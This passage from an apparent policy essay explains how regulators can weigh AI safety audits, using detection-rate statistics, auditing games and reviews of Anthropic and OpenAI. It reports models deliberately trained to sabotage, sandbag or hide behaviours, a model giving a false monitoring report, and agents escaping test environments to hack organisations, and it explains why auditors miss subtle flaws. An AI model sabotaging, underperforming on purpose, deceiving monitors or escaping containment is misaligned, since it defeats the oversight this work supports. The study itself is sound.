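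The automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its own report. It almost always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The game therefore also showed which stage of the process was weak, which is more useful to the developer than the percentage of saboteurs caught.

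The saboteur models did not try to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to models like that. They say a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

### What ten out of ten proves

Suppose a developer's testers find all ten planted problems in a trial. Testers with a true detection rate of only 74% would do equally well about one time in 20, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. The result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 74%. For n problems found out of n:

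lowest detection rate at 95% confidence = 0.05^(1/n)

The reviewer can put this figure into the earlier example, which started from a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. At a 74% detection rate, a dangerous model has a 26% chance of passing, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is 2.9%.

| Planted problems found | Detection rate shown at 95% confidence | Chance of danger after a clean result |
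|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 6.9% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% | 6.6% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 4.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 2.9% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.6% |

To show a rate of 95%, the testers need 59 finds in 59 attempts. If they miss one, they need 92 out of 93.

These figures are cautious because they use the lowest detection rate reasonably consistent with the result. A reviewer who began by thinking every detection rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 92% after ten finds out of ten, and a clean result would then leave about a 1% chance of danger. The cautious figures seem better for a regulator, especially if the developer had any say in choosing the planted problems.

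By itself, catching all three of Anthropic's saboteurs would show only that the detection rate is at least 37%. But the researcher also found explicit examples of sabotage in all three models, so he was clearly not guessing. That is a reason to trust the method on other saboteurs as blatant as these.

The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. Ten models with the same flaw are closer to one problem than ten, since testers who recognise the first will probably recognise the rest. Running an AI auditor 16 times on one model gives a good estimate of how often it succeeds on that model, but little evidence about how it would do on the next one. A regulator that wants a meaningful count needs many different kinds of flaw, which are much harder to produce than many models.

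### Flaws that are too easy to find

Anthropic has used results like these to argue that a real model is safe. Its *2025 pilot risk report* states that the company's audit methods caught "simulated instances of subtle misaligned behavior" in both exercises it had run. Anthropic conceded that good test models are hard to make, but took the results as initial evidence that its audit could detect such behaviour in Claude Opus 4.

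METR thought this might be overstated. The planted behaviours were broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger, so auditors could be expected to find them. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated problems, and the exercises gave little evidence about that. METR rated the issue minor.

The objection is correct about what a success proves, but it applies much less to a failure, because testers who miss a broad and obvious flaw will very probably miss a subtle one too. A trial with easy flaws can therefore lower the grade of a developer's evidence a lot but raise it only a little.

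One reply is to plant flaws of graded difficulty and report a detection rate for each grade. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from sample conversations. Every version then received weaker or stronger training against confessing. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

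With only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results varied widely with how the target had been trained. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It did little better than plain conversation on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

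These results support METR's objection. METR points out that the planted model in both studies it cites had learned from invented documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that models made this way are the easiest to audit.

The kind of behaviour mattered as much as the training. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries from a separate auditing program, the first figure fell to 37 and the second rose to 41. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing which behaviour to plant. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, so the success rates matter less than the differences between them.

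Grading planted flaws by difficulty shows reviewers where a process begins to fail. If testers find nine in ten of the obvious flaws but three in ten of the subtle ones, reviewers should expect them to find an even smaller share of subtler flaws. But reviewers can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of, and a real model may fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

Another reply is to have outsiders design the flaws. A developer's own staff know which methods their colleagues will use, and may unintentionally plant flaws that those methods can find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a game between two teams. One team made five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and chose the models and tests to defeat the other team. A referee enforced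 the rules and judged the answers.

The auditors had 160 hours between them and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. This training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

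That is far worse than Anthropic's researcher did in two hours, and the main difference is that here somebody was trying to make the flaws hard to find. The result may be too pessimistic, since nobody works to hide a flaw that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues also warn that they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, including those from an easier practice game.

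### Counting false alarms

The sandbagging game also shows why the reviewer needs to include sound models in the test. In the first phase, the auditors wrongly accused all three sound models. The opposing team had given these models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and the auditors mistook the habits for signs of deceit. Accusing all five models would have scored two out of five, the same as the auditors' final score.

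In *AuditBench*, by contrast, every model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. The 58% figure therefore measures how often the investigator's list includes the right guess. A developer would still have to work out which guess was right, and an investigator that produced ten guesses about every sound model would be of limited use.

False alarms make both alarms and clean results weaker evidence. Suppose the testers find ten planted problems out of ten but also raise an alarm about half of the sound models. At a detection rate of 74%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result falls from 3.7 to 1.9, and the chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean result rises from 2.9% to 5.4%. An alarm becomes nearly worthless, because even with perfect detection it would only double the odds of danger.

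The models meant to be sound also need to be checked. In Anthropic's game, one of the two models without sabotage training gave a false and misleading report when assigned to monitor another AI. An auditor who objects to such a model has arguably found a real problem, so the referee should read the reasons for each alarm before counting it as false.

### Running the test without warning

A developer that knows a trial is coming can assign its best people, give them extra time and practise on published examples. The regulator can make all of this harder, although some remedies need help from a few people inside the company.

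Timing is the easiest part, because developers test many intermediate versions of a model during training. The regulator could put a planted model among them, labelled like any other. The few engineers who load it onto the company's systems would have to know it was planted, but the testing team would not be told. Afterwards the regulator could compare the hours the testers spent on planted and ordinary models, and ask them to guess which models had been planted. If they guess well, the trial measured how carefully they work when they know they are being tested, as with the laboratories.

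Unusual behavior can reveal that a model has a planted problem. In Anthropic's game, all five models, including the sound ones, misbehaved more than the publicly released version, so a tester who knew the normal model would have noticed something unusual about each. The regulator should give its sound models a similar amount of extra training on harmless material, so that unusual behavior alone doesn't show which models have planted problems.

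The flaws also have to be new each time. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, which helps research but also lets developers tune their methods to those 14 behaviours. A regulator could use the published set for practice and keep a private set for the trial, replacing each flaw once a developer has seen the answer. It would also need to stop companies facing the same trial from sharing answers, with a rule like the one against sending samples to another laboratory.

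For the virus example, a regulator would be unwise to create a model that can help make a dangerous virus. It could instead choose a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty, take a model that can troubleshoot it, and train copies to hide the ability unless the user gives a password. Taylor and colleagues, who used passwords this way, counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more, which proved that the model had the ability. Agreeing on such a check beforehand would avoid a dispute like the one over diethylstilbestrol.

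Time is a more serious obstacle. To confirm the 90% detection rate assumed for the virologists, the regulator would need them to find the planted problem in 29 trials out of 29. At two months per trial, one team would take nearly five years, and by then the developer would have changed its methods. Running many full trials is practical only for processes that are mostly automated or as quick as the two-hour audit.

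When human testing is slow, the regulator can plant problems in a single stage of it. For example, it might mix 60 transcripts that contain evidence of a hidden ability with several hundred that don't, give them all to the people who read transcripts, and have a result within days. That would not measure whether the virologists' questions could have brought out the ability. A few full trials a year, with the results pooled for as long as the method stays the same, would give a rough answer to that. Even one miss would be worth investigating, and the developer should then do what a failing laboratory has to do and re-examine earlier models that passed the same test.

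## How much confidence an outside review deserves

Many regulators will leave the detailed work to a public institute, private assessor or other outside reviewer, and read the resulting review. But a reviewer whose process is weak can miss that a test was too weak to detect a dangerous model, so the regulator also has to judge that process.

An earlier example assumed a 20% chance that the developer's process was weak and a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Her confirmation that the process was sound cut the chance of danger after a clean result from 2.5% to 1.2%. If she would notice a weak process only half the time, her confirmation lowers the chance that the process was weak from 20% to 11%, and the chance of danger only to 1.9%. If she would notice it nine times in ten, the chance of danger falls to 1.3%.

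In practice, the regulator has to guess how often a reviewer would notice a problem, based on what the reviewer could see, how much time she had and who could change her report.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the auditing research institute AVERI and his colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the more confidence readers can place in an audit's findings.

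| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Report mainly on one system's properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
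| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the findings | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of management decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or by having an AI system summarise it for them.

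Only an audit at the top level rules out serious deception, and nobody can do one yet. A regulator should therefore treat every current review as conditional on the company having been honest about what the reviewer could not check. METR said much the same about its 2025 review of Anthropic.

The levels could also mislead a regulator the way Good Laboratory Practice misled some toxicologists. A level measures how much the auditors could see and how little they took on trust, but not whether they understood what they saw. A team with full access to the virus case but no virologist might never notice that the list of laboratory steps was incomplete. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected. Several of them work for organisations that review AI companies,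 including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing as well as experience of it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest review of this kind so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup affects how long any safety case stays valid. A developer that allows for a year of expected improvement has allowed for too little if that improvement arrives in six months.

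METR's work occupied about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took roughly six person-months on a single question, compared with about four for the whole review of DeepMind's scheming case. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, and records of how much code people and AI agents were writing. It also held about 15 interviews.

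The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further.

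thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. That argument no longer worked once unreleased internal models were included.

Deep access also let METR compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

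*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a reviewer checking it for errors could have passed it. But a reader could take it to mean 1.2 or 1.9, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. From reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

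METR still depended on Anthropic for nearly all its information. Anthropic withheld relevant material in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR says its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so the material it never received might have changed that view again.

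According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their finding. Anthropic's preferred answer is harder to determine. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might welcome rapid progress even if regulators did not.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

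METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public can't examine that evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own conclusions, so it has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

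A reader can still examine the benchmark estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models, or those models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than their competitors. The published numbers alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the rate.

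The parts Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because METR's most worrying conclusion, that progress could speed up further, depends on that analysis. METR's interviews and the company's staff surveys were consistent with a doubling. However, METR calls such self-reports hard to interpret, and in May it criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey.

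Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide a "roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company was right to make them.

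The second reason is a good one if the hidden material explains how to speed up AI research. But outsiders can't tell whether it does, and the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. Both reasons are arguments against publication, but not strong arguments against showing the full report to a regulator that can keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend this division, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full report for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

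A second team of reviewers could also read the full evidence and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's. Agreement would show that METR's interpretation was not unique to METR, but both teams would still be relying on Anthropic's data.

Redactions need not be this damaging. When METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four companies early in 2026, it could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing from its report, apart from the cases noted there. A regulator should ask for a statement like this with every review, because without one, readers may not be able to tell whether the redactions were minor or removed most of the substance.

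### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations. Depending on the work, evaluators may see versions of a model saved at different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible. thezvi gives the terms of each agreement.

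| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | It needs OpenAI's approval to publish most of what staff tell it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own checks may have missed | It covers one run, and is narrower than METR had proposed |
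| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's review is the most detailed of the four. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what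 readers can judge.

A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish information from its discussions with them only if OpenAI officially confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Attestation has some value, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of what happened. But a reviewer interviews staff largely to find out where the official account is wrong. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find the logs, readers will learn only that the company declined to confirm something. The company might be protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassment, and readers can't tell which. The regulator could reduce the problem by receiving the unattested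 statements in confidence, with the company's reason for each refusal.

Critics object mainly that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. thezvi points out that the assessors have short engagements, cannot see the company's internal Slack messages and are limited in whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of such an evaluator. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face, but the agreement does not include this. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

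Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer, he wrote. The three had a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what they say. OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, and employees who know this may be more guarded with the new assessors.

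The agreements are still an improvement on reading published documents, and OpenAI describes this as a first phase. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results affect release decisions. For now, a regulator could give real weight to what these assessors find on the subjects they examine, but should give OpenAI no credit on subjects that none of them examined.

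### Who pays, who chooses and who has time

A reviewer who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR takes no payment for its reviews and is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. But companies give it free use of their models, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs their permission to do another review, so a company can punish an unwelcome finding by not inviting METR back.

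Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should probably treat it as help with OpenAI's own process and seek an independent opinion of that process elsewhere.

In all these cases the developer agreed to the reviewer, and usually to the subject of the review as well. A developer could therefore try several reviewers in private and show the regulator only a favourable review. If each of five reviewers had an independent 20% chance of passing a weak safety case, a developer who tried all five would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Discarding unwelcome test runs creates the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The developer should have to tell the regulator about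 every reviewer it engaged, or the regulator should choose the reviewer.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One method would be a levy on developers, paid into a fund that the regulator controls. Developers would still pay for the reviews, but none could reward or punish a particular reviewer.

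Independence won't help much if the reviewers are too busy. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published its review of one section on 20 October and of another on 5 November. Meanwhile, it was also running the eleven-week assessment, testing a new Claude model before its release, and spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system with someone from Redwood Research. A regulator deciding on a release in August would have had neither review.

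Because there are so few reviewers, reviews of different companies may also share the same mistakes. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If its methods miss a kind of danger, they may miss it at all five companies. A regulator should want some of those companies to have a different reviewer, even a slightly less experienced one.

Reviewers also have to keep secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer can cite such incidents when it refuses access, so a reviewer who wants to see more has to spend money on security as well as analysts.

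### Whether the tested model is the released one

One claim in the virus case was that the model on the website is the one the testers examined. A reviewer might spend two months with a model and still be unable to say whether the public is using the same one. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raised this problem in August 2026, saying that outsiders have no way to confirm that the system a company released is the one that was tested. The company may have trained the model further, removed a safeguard to make it faster, or loaded the wrong file.

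A cryptographic hash can help a regulator check that the released model is the one the reviewer tested. The hash is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The reviewer can calculate it when testing begins and give it to the regulator. At release, an inspector calculates the code again from the file on the company's servers, and if the two codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. The reviewer should record the surrounding software in the same way, including the model's standing instructions, tools and filters, because a change to any of these can alter what users can get from an unchanged model.

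A dishonest company could show the reviewer one model and use another to answer the public. To make this harder, the reviewer can keep a secret list of questions with the tested model's answers, and later ask the public website the same questions. Suppose the company agrees to settings under which the same model always gives the same answer, and a substituted model would answer 2% of such questions differently. With 150 questions, there is about a 95% chance that at least one answer will differ. This check would not detect a model that behaves differently only when the prompt contains a particular password.

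The check also has to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when they no longer apply. They also want automated monitoring to detect changes in how a released model behaves. In the virus case, a new model file would suspend the clean result until someone showed that the change didn't matter.

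### Who inspects the reviewers

Financial auditing faced a similar problem. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could discipline auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist certificates, so a regulator could see that an auditor was qualified to assess, say, security but not biology.

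Such a body could read the unredacted reviews and check whether the evidence supports the published conclusions. It could also test reviewers the way the previous section described for developers. With a developer's help, it might plant ten errors in a set of test records, such as a miscounted survey answer or results from the wrong version of a model, and see how many a review team finds. That would take some of the guesswork out of estimating how often reviewers notice a weak process, though only for errors like the planted ones.

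The inspecting body would need people who understand frontier AI, and most of them already work for the developers or the reviewers. If it recruited from METR, its inspectors might go easy on former colleagues, and METR would have fewer people to do reviews. Withdrawing accreditation would also be a hard threat to carry out while there are only a handful of reviewers, because the regulator might have nobody left to send. Until there are more, the inspecting body would do better to publish what it finds about each review, so that a regulator can give a careless review less weight without banning the reviewer.

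## What regulators can do with a graded finding

After deciding how far to trust a review, a regulator still has to decide what to do about the model. It can approve or refuse the release, ask for more evidence, approve the model for limited use, require monitoring, or set an end date for the approval.

### Decisions between yes and no

The fuller version of the virus case rested on five claims. The regulator's decision should depend on which of them the reviewer graded as weak.

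| Claim with weak evidence | A decision that fits |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified every laboratory step where a model could help | Ask for more evidence, such as a list from a second team that has not seen the first |
| The model cannot manage those steps | Approve it only for vetted biologists who can already manage them |
| Users will not find a cheap way to make it manage them | Approve it for three months, with outsiders paid to keep trying |
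| The model file is secure against theft | Refuse until the company fixes its security, because a thief would ignore any condition on use |
| The model on the website is the one the testers tested | Approve it once an inspector has compared the two files |

A condition on use replaces one claim with another, which also needs evidence. If only vetted biologists may use the model, the developer has to show that its vetting works and that people don't share their accounts, rather than that the model can't help anybody. Monitoring also needs evidence, including evidence that it is fast enough, because a system that spots misuse after a week is not much help if a user can get the whole protocol in an afternoon.

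An expiry date limits how long the regulator depends on a weak claim. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody publishes a cheap way to get the model through the laboratory steps. The chance of this happening is about 6% over three months and about 21% over a year. Four consecutive three-month approvals carry the same total risk as one twelve-month approval, unless somebody retests the model before each renewal and the regulator is willing to refuse renewal. An expiry date is also useless if the company has published the model file, since nobody can recall the copies.

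Medicines regulators have long made this kind of decision. The EU can give a drug a conditional authorisation, which lasts for a year at a time and obliges the company to finish further studies. In the United States, some companies were years late with the studies they had promised in return for early approval, and in 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration require that such a study be under way before it approves the drug. An AI regulator should expect similar delays, because a developer that already has permission to release its model has little reason to hurry with the missing test. The approval should therefore lapse automatically if the developer doesn't finish the test on time.

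### How much evidence a severe harm requires

A regulator can accept weaker evidence about a nuisance than about a catastrophe, and the likelihood ratio shows how much weaker. Suppose a new model might be able to do three harmful things: write convincing scam messages, break into company networks, or help an untrained person make a deadly virus. The reviewer starts with a 10% chance of each. The regulator will tolerate a remaining chance of 5% for the scams, 1% for the break-ins and 0.1% for the virus. To find the strength of evidence it needs, the regulator divides the starting odds of danger by the odds it will tolerate:

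likelihood ratio needed = starting odds of danger ÷ tolerated odds of danger

For the virus, this is 1/9 divided by 1/999, or 111. The last column below assumes, as before, that a safe model has a 95% chance of a clean result.

| Ability | Tolerated chance | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 5% | 2.1 | 55% |
| Network break-ins | 1% | 11 | 91% |
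| Deadly virus | 0.1% | 111 | 99.1% |

The hypothetical two-month test, with its likelihood ratio of 9.5, is ample for the scams, slightly too weak for the break-ins and far too weak for the virus. Better testing is unlikely to produce strong enough evidence for the virus. To demonstrate a detection rate of 99.1%, testers would have to find well over 300 planted problems without missing one.

There are two other ways to close the gap. If the developer can show that careful choices about training data cut the starting chance from 10% to 1%, the ratio needed for the virus falls from 111 to about 10. Or the regulator can limit who uses the model. If restricting it to vetted biologists makes misuse ten times less likely, the regulator can tolerate ten times the chance that the model has the ability, and the ratio needed falls to 11. Either would bring the two-month test close to sufficient, but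 somebody has to check the evidence for the factor of ten as carefully as the test.

The tolerated chances of danger in the table are political choices. A reviewer can report that a 1.2% chance of danger remains, but she can't use virology to decide whether the public should accept it.

### European Union

Companies can offer a frontier model in the EU without prior approval. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks, and to report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report, much like a safety case, by the time they release a model. In it they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

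The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. A company that used poor elicitation should therefore leave a wider margin. The Code has no scale for grading evidence, but a reviewer's grade would help regulators decide whether the margin is wide enough.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or because the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments that would reduce the risk,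 the Commission can make them binding. This is the closest thing to an approval with conditions in force in the places considered here, although it happens after release.

A developer that doesn't follow the Code bears the burden of showing that it complies by other adequate means. But the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A clean result from a two-day test would hardly meet that standard, though it might well justify starting an evaluation on the ground that the company's information is insufficient.

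The first formal cases may be close. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. AI agents from each company had escaped test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Officially, the Commission had only requested information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since, and that it received their replies on 24 November.

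The companies can argue that the Act exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Article 55's mention of risks from a model's development helps the Commission, but a court may have to settle the point. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the first big case under these powers would depend partly on how well the companies had assessed a risk, which is a question of degree.

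### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

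The law gives no official the power to stop a release or to reject a framework for being poor. If a company promises in its framework that two employees will question each new model for two days, and they do, the company has kept its promise. The attorney general could act if the company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, for instance by claiming that outside virologists took part when none did. But an honest description of a weak test is not a false statement, and the law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

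*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law more generously. In its account, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The report treats the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and it says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. It also says that how much detail the frameworks must include is one of the decisions that will shape how the law works. That decision matters a lot for grading because the state can hold a company only to what it wrote. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" commits the company to almost nothing, while one that names the methods, the hours and the scores that count as alarming gives outsiders specific commitments to check.

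New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### United Kingdom

British regulators can't require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing, and can't stop its release if they think the risk is unacceptable. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made this complaint in September. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models only when developers agree. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model.

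In November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed a law that would change this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including gaps in pre-release safety evidence and in the independent verification of safety claims. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the remedies. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent verification, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

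A duty to substantiate puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the proposed powers would cover most of the decisions in the first table. The committee also divides the work sensibly. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. In the earlier example, ministers would choose the 0.1% and AISI would help judge whether a test comes close to it. But the strictness of the duty depends on what the regulator counts as substantiated. Without written grades, or something similar, one official might accept the two-day report and another might send it back.

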